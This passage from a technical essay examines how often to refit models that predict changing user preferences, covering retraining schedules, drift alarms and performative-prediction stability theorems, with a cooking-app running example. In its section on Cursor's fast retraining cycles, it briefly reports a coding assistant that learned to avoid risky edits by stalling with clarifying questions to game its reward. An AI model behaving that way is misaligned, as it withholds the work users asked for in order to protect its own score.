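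The fixed schedule did best on two of the nine datasets, where the data probably followed a regular cycle. On an artificial dataset whose correct answers reversed every ten batches, the best retraining interval was two batches when retraining used few resources, and jumped to ten when it used many. The square-root formula, which assumes steady change, would have predicted a gradual increase. An app whose users change with school terms or seasons might do best to refit just after each change.

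In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) object that CARA assumes the task stays equally difficult and the data barely change. Their method forecasts how well each possible model would perform in future by fitting a simple regression to the results of a handful of earlier models. The regression uses when each model was trained, when it was tested and how far the data had shifted in between. The method then estimates the range of total costs with and without a refit, and compares the two at the 95th percentile, a pessimistic estimate.

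In tests on seven datasets, this method had the lowest overall cost on six, and CARA was slightly ahead on flight delays. Several of the differences were tiny, but the gain was clearer on the electricity data. When the cost of refitting was low, this method made 2.5 refits on average and reached 75% accuracy there, compared with 0.33 refits and 66% for CARA's threshold version. The best schedule in hindsight would have made 5.6 refits and reached 83%, so even the better method refitted too rarely. Regol and colleagues also found that a wrong estimate of the cost of refitting made little difference, which fits the shallow minimum in the formula above.

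They also prove an upper limit on the number of refits worth making. Measure performance by the error rate, let α be the cost of a refit in the same unit, and suppose that training on one more period's data changes the error rate by at most g. Over T periods, the best schedule has at most

T − √(α/g)

refits. With α = 0.5, g = 0.01 and twelve periods, the limit is 12 − 7.1 = 4.9, so developers should refit at most four times. The square-root formula, with a = 0.01 and c = 0.5, suggests an interval of ten periods, or about one refit. The limit is therefore loose, and it is most useful when it falls below one, because the developers then know that they need not refit at all.

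Regol and colleagues' main experiments used about seven earlier models to learn the pattern. That many is easy to collect for flight delays. But if the app's developers refit their long-run responses every three months and must wait twelve weeks to check each forecast's accuracy, they would need nearly two years to collect seven results. By then the early results might describe a very different group of users.

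### Why a simple schedule can beat an alarm

Neither of these methods accounts for the delay between deciding to refit and releasing the new model. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) included this delay and a fixed budget of refits in 3,933 simulated runs. Each artificial data stream had 10,000 steps, began to change halfway through, and had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 refits. One method spread its refits evenly, another refitted when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and a third refitted when ADWIN, a drift detector, found a change. The table shows average accuracy after the change for models that stayed fixed between refits.

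| Method | Sudden change | Gradual change | Change that goes back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never refit | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The even schedule clearly did better than the alarms when the change was sudden or gradual. The alarms seemed to do better when the data switched back and forth, but the error threshold's lead over the schedule was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The error threshold used 66–77% of its budget reacting to noise before anything had changed. ADWIN reacted too little under gradual change, using only 30% of its budget, because recent errors never differed sharply enough from earlier ones. Habituation and growing reliance would produce gradual change, so an alarm of this kind could easily miss them.

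Delays also reduced the number of refits. Dasari's rules did not allow a new refit to start until the last one was in use. With a delay of 520 steps and a refit scheduled every 500, every other refit was skipped, leaving about 10 of the 20 budgeted. The app's developers would have this problem if they planned a refit every four weeks but needed five weeks to train and check each model. Waiting twelve weeks for users' tastes to develop makes the data old, but the developers can still start another refit in the meantime.

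For models that learn a little from every new observation, no method of scheduling full refits beat never refitting by more than a trivial amount, even with very long delays. This is the result that differs most from common practice. If it held for preference dynamics, developers could stop worrying about refit intervals, but Dasari used a simple linear model and assumed that the correct answer arrives immediately after each prediction. Continual updates could keep the app's predictions of Ana's next click fresh because it records each click immediately, but it can't immediately observe how twelve weeks of barbecue videos will change her taste.

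The simulations also favour a schedule by making the refit budget a hard limit. An early false alarm could leave the alarm-based method without a refit when it needed one later, whereas a company could usually pay for one more in an emergency. Dasari suggests combining a regular schedule with extra refits after an alarm but did not test this. This combination seems the best default for the cooking app. The developers should also check the model whenever they change the policy, the interface or the underlying AI model, since they know those dates in advance without a statistical test.

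### How often developers refit now

AI developers already retrain some of their models very often, but the published accounts are about policies, such as chatbots, and preference models, which predict which of two responses a person would prefer now. Neither kind of model predicts how that person's preferences will change.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, a weekly cycle at Anthropic. Paid crowdworkers talked to an assistant and chose the better of two responses at each turn. About once a week, the researchers updated the preference model and the assistant with the new choices, then gave the crowdworkers the new assistant. The main benefit was better data, because the crowdworkers compared better responses as the assistant improved. A new policy leads to situations that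 are rare in the old data, which is a reason to refit even if nobody's preferences have changed.

Meta's cycle was slower but involved the public. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots with invented personalities on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. For each, it rebuilt part of the training data from recent conversations. It also trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. It tested each version for seven days against the one before, and seven of the eight increased both of its measures of engagement.

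The exception shows that even a recently refit model can be unreliable if the policy changes too much. The preference model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, above the normal range of 50–65%. On conversations from internal testers, it scored them higher in only 43.7%. When people used the new version, their engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot into areas where the preference model was unreliable, and they now treat a figure above 65% as a warning. Developers of a preference dynamics model could similarly refit whenever the policy has changed by a set amount, however little time has passed.

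Meta optimized for engagement, and a seven-day test can't show what users will prefer in the long run. A team that picked the winner of each test after one week could keep choosing features whose appeal later fades, as the warm chatbots' appeal did in the month-long trial. Refitting more often would not correct this, because each refit would use the same kind of short-term evidence.

The fastest published cycles come from Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor releases a new version of its coding assistant as often as every five hours. The data science site Daily Dose of DS dates the post to March 2026. In each cycle, Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. *Improving Cursor Tab with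 online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of its autocomplete feature, which handles over 400 million requests a day, and collect data for the next. It also says that most other providers release a new model only every few months.

These cycles are possible because feedback arrives quickly. A programmer accepts or rejects an autocomplete suggestion immediately, and the coding assistant usually gets a reaction within an hour. Cursor expects feedback to slow down as its assistant takes on longer tasks and people check on it less often. The app's long-run responses are an extreme case of slow feedback, since they take months to appear.

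Fast training can also change what users experience before anyone plans for it. Cursor's assistant received no penalty for code it did not write, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The share of responses with edits fell until the company noticed and changed the reward. A model fitted before this happened would have described how users respond to an assistant that made more edits and asked fewer questions.

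Jackson and colleagues consider the user the hardest part of the environment to simulate, and they train on real users partly to avoid the errors of a simulated one. This removes one source of error from training, but it doesn't tell developers how the policy will affect the people who use it. To predict that from experience, developers need users who have spent a long time with a similar policy. If a new version is deployed every five hours, the same person could encounter about 400 versions in twelve weeks. The logs would then show the combined effect of all those versions, and no one would have used any single version for more than five hours.

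## Does refitting ever become unnecessary?

Developers could stop refitting if repeated refits converged on one model, or if they built a model that stayed accurate as its users changed. Researchers have proved that refits converge for some kinds of model, but only under strict conditions, and the resulting model may describe people whose tastes the system has already changed. Building a model that stays accurate for longer looks more promising, although most of the evidence comes from simulations.

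### When repeated refits settle

A model is performatively stable if refitting it on the data its own deployment produces returns the same model. In the earlier coin example, repeated refitting quickly approaches such a model. The first model had θ = 0.2 and predicted a 70% chance of heads, but its launch raised the true chance to 75%. A refit gives θ = 0.25, which raises the chance to 76.25%, and the next refit gives θ = 0.2625. Each change in θ is a quarter of the one before, so θ approaches 0.267, where the predicted and true chances of heads are both 76.7%.

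Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges like this for a whole class of models. Their condition uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how much the data change when the deployed model changes: if the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart. The curvature γ measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters do. Refitting converges to a single stable model if

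ε < γ/β,

that is, if users' sensitivity to the model is small relative to the curvature of the loss.

Repeated refitting converges when εβ/γ is below 1, because each refit is then a contraction, meaning it brings any two starting models closer together. Two models that are d apart produce data at most εd apart. Because the loss has a sharp minimum, refitting on those two sets of data gives models at most (β/γ) × εd apart. When εβ/γ is 0.5, five refits leave at most about 3% of the original distance to the stable model. At 0.9, it can take 22 refits to get below 10%.

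Perdomo and colleagues also show that refitting can fail to converge if any one of these conditions doesn't hold. In their simplest example, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts 0 produces the outcome 1, so the refit model predicts 1, which produces the outcome 0, and the cycle repeats forever. Cutoffs can cause similar jumps in real outcomes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold. An app that shows a video only when predicted interest passes a certain level could create a similar jump.

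### When users remember earlier models

The theorem assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the data also depend on the current state of the population, which earlier models helped to shape. If ε now limits the effect of both the model and the population's state, refitting converges when

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

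This condition is stricter because a change in the model affects the data twice, once directly and again later through the people it has changed. In an example adapted from theirs, the model predicts that the next outcome will equal the last one, and the actual next outcome is 1 + 0.6 × prediction + 0.6 × last outcome. Starting from 1, the outcomes are 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep growing. Without the last-outcome term, which represents memory, they would be 1.6, 1.96 and 2.18, and would settle at 2.5.

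Developers could wait for people to finish reacting before each refit. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants. One group responded to the bank's current model, another to the model from one round earlier, and the third to the model from two rounds earlier. The model stopped changing sooner when it was refit every round, but refitting every third round usually took fewer refits. Unless people responded very strongly, the model became accurate long before it stopped changing under either schedule, so a bank could probably have stopped refitting early without losing much accuracy.

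Waiting is harder for the cooking app because its users may take twelve weeks to react fully, while the limit on preference change discussed earlier allows the data to be at most ten weeks old. Brown and colleagues also caution that an institution has no clear way to verify that people respond by a fixed rule or to determine how sensitive that rule is. They recommend reading their guarantees as conditional statements.

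### When the model has a strong influence

Both theorems require the model's influence to be fairly weak. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that refitting can also settle when the influence is strong, as long as something about the outcome doesn't depend on the model. He gives the example of predicting how long people will watch a video. The watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. On average,

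outcome = αf* + βf,

where f* is the stable signal (here, quality), f is the deployed prediction, and α and β are the strengths of the two effects. This β measures feedback and has nothing to do with the smoothness above. Each refit minimizes the squared error plus a penalty δ on large predictions, which gives

next f = (αf* + βf)/(1 + δ).

The predictions converge from any starting point if |β| is below 1 + δ, and otherwise they don't.

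Suppose α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0. In units of f*, successive refits starting from f = 0 give 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. At 2 the prediction is correct, but half of the watch time it predicts comes from the platform's influence.

If β is 1.5, the refits give 1, 2.5 and 4.75 and never settle. With a penalty of δ = 1, they give 0.5, 0.875 and 1.16, again approaching 2. But the true outcome is then 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4, so the model settles on a prediction that is half the correct value. Hardt notes that this preserves the ranking of items but not the absolute numbers. The ranking may be enough for choosing which video to put at the top of a feed, but a penalty on preference change needs accurate numbers because it depends on how large the change is.

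Even the ranking can go wrong if feedback is stronger for some items than for others, a case Hardt also analyses. Suppose baking videos have a stable signal of 1 and feedback of 0.2, while barbecue videos have a signal of 0.8 and feedback of 0.5. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 for baking and 0.8/(1 − 0.5) = 1.6 for barbecue. Barbecue ranks above baking because the platform can influence barbecue's audience more easily.

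Hardt's formula can also reduce the number of refits needed. In the example with β = 0.5 and no penalty, the first refit raised the prediction by 1 and the second by 0.5. Dividing the second increase by the first gives β, which the developers can use to calculate the stable prediction, 2, without refitting again.

The shortcut fails if users are changing for other reasons, because two successive updates can't separate the strength of feedback from outside change. Suppose the stable signal rises from 1 to 1.2 between the two refits. The predictions are then 0, 1 and 1.7, so the ratio gives an estimated β of 0.7 and an estimated settling point of 3.3. If the signal stays at 1.2, the predictions will actually settle at 2.4.

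When the signal or the feedback keeps changing, the initial model's influence still fades with repeated refitting, provided that |β| stays clearly below 1 + δ, but the model may never stabilize. If the signal alternates between 1 in winter and 2 in summer, with β = 0.5 and one refit per season, the predictions eventually alternate between 2.67 and 3.33. The model fitted in winter predicts 2.67 for the summer, when the outcome will be 3.33, and the model fitted in summer makes the opposite error for the winter. These errors recur every year unless the model's state includes the season.

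Farina and Perdomo drop all assumptions about how people respond, but obtain a weaker kind of stability. They consider learning methods whose average loss, over a long enough period, is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If a developer picks at random among all the models such a method has produced, the mixture is stable on average. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, refitting on all past data instead of only the latest moves the prediction towards one half. When people remember earlier models, the result is that no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss than the whole sequence of models did on the data that arose.

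This guarantee still requires refitting, since the sequence includes a new model for every round. It also compares models only on the data that arose, and a different model might have influenced people differently and so produced different data. Farina and Perdomo point to earlier proofs that, in the worst case, a stable solution has the highest loss after deployment of any available model.

### Does stability carry over to preference dynamics?

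These theorems are about predictors, but the cooking app's developers use a preference dynamics model to choose a policy, and the policy then affects the users. A slight change in the model may change the policy completely. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover the network in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method, because a neural network's loss doesn't have a single sharp minimum in its parameters. Mandal and colleagues' framework, in which the way users change depends on the policy, is a closer match, but the app would still have a second model between the data and the policy.

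The earlier limit on preference change shows how this can go wrong. The developers allow a policy only if k is below 0.16. Suppose running the policy builds trust, which raises k to 0.18, and k falls back to 0.14 when the policy stops. The developers measure 0.14 and approve the policy, then refit, measure 0.18 and withdraw it, then refit and approve it again. This cycle never settles, even though each estimate is accurate when they make it.

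Now suppose the policy causes habituation instead, so that k is 0.14 while the policy runs and 0.18 while it doesn't. If the app starts with the policy, each refit gives 0.14 and the developers keep the policy. If the app starts without it, each refit gives 0.18 and they keep blocking it. Both situations are stable, and which one users get depends only on whether the app started with the policy.

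Stability can also hide the change that developers want to prevent. With k = 0.14, users close more than 99.9% of the gap to the policy's target within a year. After that, their tastes hardly move. A model fit only to these users' recent logs will predict almost no change, the next month's data will match that prediction, and a penalty measured from current tastes will be close to zero. In their survey of performative prediction, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never give developers a reason to change the model. Developers can check for stability by refitting on current data and seeing whether the new model does any better. They need records of users' original tastes to measure how far users have moved, and a comparison group to estimate how much of that movement the app caused.

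### Adding tenure, exposure and trust

As the earlier examples of trust and satiation showed, a model goes out of date more slowly if its state includes the things that make users' responses change. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) analyses a model of people's responses that leaves out one feature people react to. It shows that the resulting error is at most the feature's largest value multiplied by the strength of its effect, and does not shrink as the sample grows. Similarly, a model without trust could get k wrong by up to 0.10 however many users the app had.

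The logs already contain tenure and exposure (how much of something a user has already seen), but measuring trust requires ratings or surveys. Each added variable also divides the data into smaller groups. Twelve months of tenure, five levels of exposure and three levels of trust make 180 combinations. An app with 9,000 users would have an average of 50 people in each, but far fewer in those with the longest tenure, because most people leave earlier. Developers can assume that k changes smoothly between neighbouring combinations, but that assumption may be wrong.

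Experiments on people have shown that some of these variables matter. In the month-long chatbot trial, for instance, the appeal of a warm chatbot depended on how many sessions people had already had. But nobody seems to have tested whether a preference dynamics model that includes these variables stays accurate for longer. Brown and colleagues give a theoretical reason to include the population's history, but they tested the idea only in simulation.

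### Reweighting by cohort

When the mix of users changes but each type responds as before, developers can give more weight to data from the types that have become more common. Hardt's analysis shows that they can skip this step if the model has enough data and is flexible enough to fit each type separately, as long as every type still appears. Having more type B users gives the model more data about type B, but the best prediction for a type B user stays the same. Reweighting is useful when the model is too simple to treat the types separately, or when developers need a correct average for the whole population.

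Reweighting adds noise. Suppose the old data contain 20% type B users and the current population contains 70%. Each type B user in the old data must count 3.5 times, and each type A user 0.375 times. 1,000 users weighted this way carry about as much information as 390 unweighted ones, by a standard formula. Reweighting also cannot correct for a type that is absent from the old data.

The best evidence from real people is Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that new users explained most of the change in how people used Copilot, but this finding is about usage rather than preferences.

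### Trying varied policies and planning ahead

Repeated refitting always reacts to changes that have already happened. Lin and Zrnic study a method that tries to anticipate them. The developers first deploy a range of randomly chosen models and record how people respond to each. They then fit a model of the response and use it to choose the model that should do best after people have reacted. The response model will be wrong to some extent, so Lin and Zrnic calculate how much this can cost:

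extra loss ≤ 2 × (error from a wrong response model + error from limited data).

Only the second error shrinks with more data.

They illustrate the method with a coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast θ. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 + 0.2θ + 0.1θ², but the developers assume a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. After trying forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the developers would estimate β to be 0.275.

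| How the developers choose the forecast | Forecast | True chance of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit until it settles | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.216 |
| Plan with the wrong response model | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.205 |
| Plan with the true response | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

Planning with the wrong response model removes about two thirds of the extra loss that remains after refitting. In this example, the formula's upper bound on the extra loss is 0.05, and the actual extra loss is about 0.005.

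In the table, the forecast with the lowest error is 100% heads, even though the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. Its error is lowest because the forecast makes the coin more predictable. An app that planned only for accuracy could steer its users in the same way, so its developers would have to include the penalty on preference change in the planning objective.

Planning with a response model needs much less data than searching without one. Halving the error from limited data takes about four times as many observations with a response model, compared with about 2,000 times as many under the guarantee for a method that assumes nothing about the response and has ten parameters to choose. But the error from an inaccurate response model can be large. If 5% of people behave in ways the model can't capture, and losses lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee for planning with the model allows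 an extra loss of up to 0.2. Lin and Zrnic also warn that a crude model may represent some demographic groups badly.

Tests of the method used only simulated data. In them, the method quickly reached a loss that depended on how wrong the response model was, while simple retraining quickly got stuck at a worse solution. The method also assumes that people respond immediately. On the cooking app, each policy might have to run for twelve weeks before its effect was clear, and some randomly chosen policies would change users' tastes in the way the developers hope to prevent. The experiment would therefore need its own limit on how extreme any policy could be.

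### Allowing for a range of responses

Developers can also choose a policy that stays acceptable across a range of possible responses. In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) study a version of this in which each refit minimizes the worst loss over all datasets within a set distance of the observed one. They prove that these refits also converge, under a condition like that of Perdomo and colleagues but with an extra factor for how much searching for the worst case amplifies a change in the data.

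The protection can have serious drawbacks. The synthetic data had a majority group with 80% of the cases and a minority group with 20%. The table shows accuracy after 30 refits when people responded only weakly to the model.

| Group | Ordinary refitting | Worst-case refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 89.3% | 68.7% |
| Minority | 54.0% | 67.0% |
| Everyone | 83.4% | 68.4% |

The minority gained 13 points and the majority lost more than 20. The only related test on people is Hashimoto and colleagues' autocomplete experiment, which used a similar training method.

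This method creates alternative datasets by reweighting the cases it already has. That covers changes in the mix of users, but it can't produce a response that nobody has yet shown. To prepare for changes within users, the app's developers would have to choose a range themselves, for example by requiring that a policy stay within the limit for any k from 0.14 to 0.24. The policy they approved earlier would fail this test.

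The developers could replace the policy with a gentler one. Suppose showing half as many barbecue videos halves the speed at which tastes change. The policy would then stay within the limit until k reached 0.32 instead of 0.16. If k starts at 0.14 and rises by 0.002 a week, that takes 90 weeks instead of ten. The app gives up some engagement, and Ana may wait longer to discover that she likes barbecue, but an estimate of k can be much older before it leads to a wrong decision. The developers would still have to measure k in case it changed suddenly, even while they weren't refitting the model.
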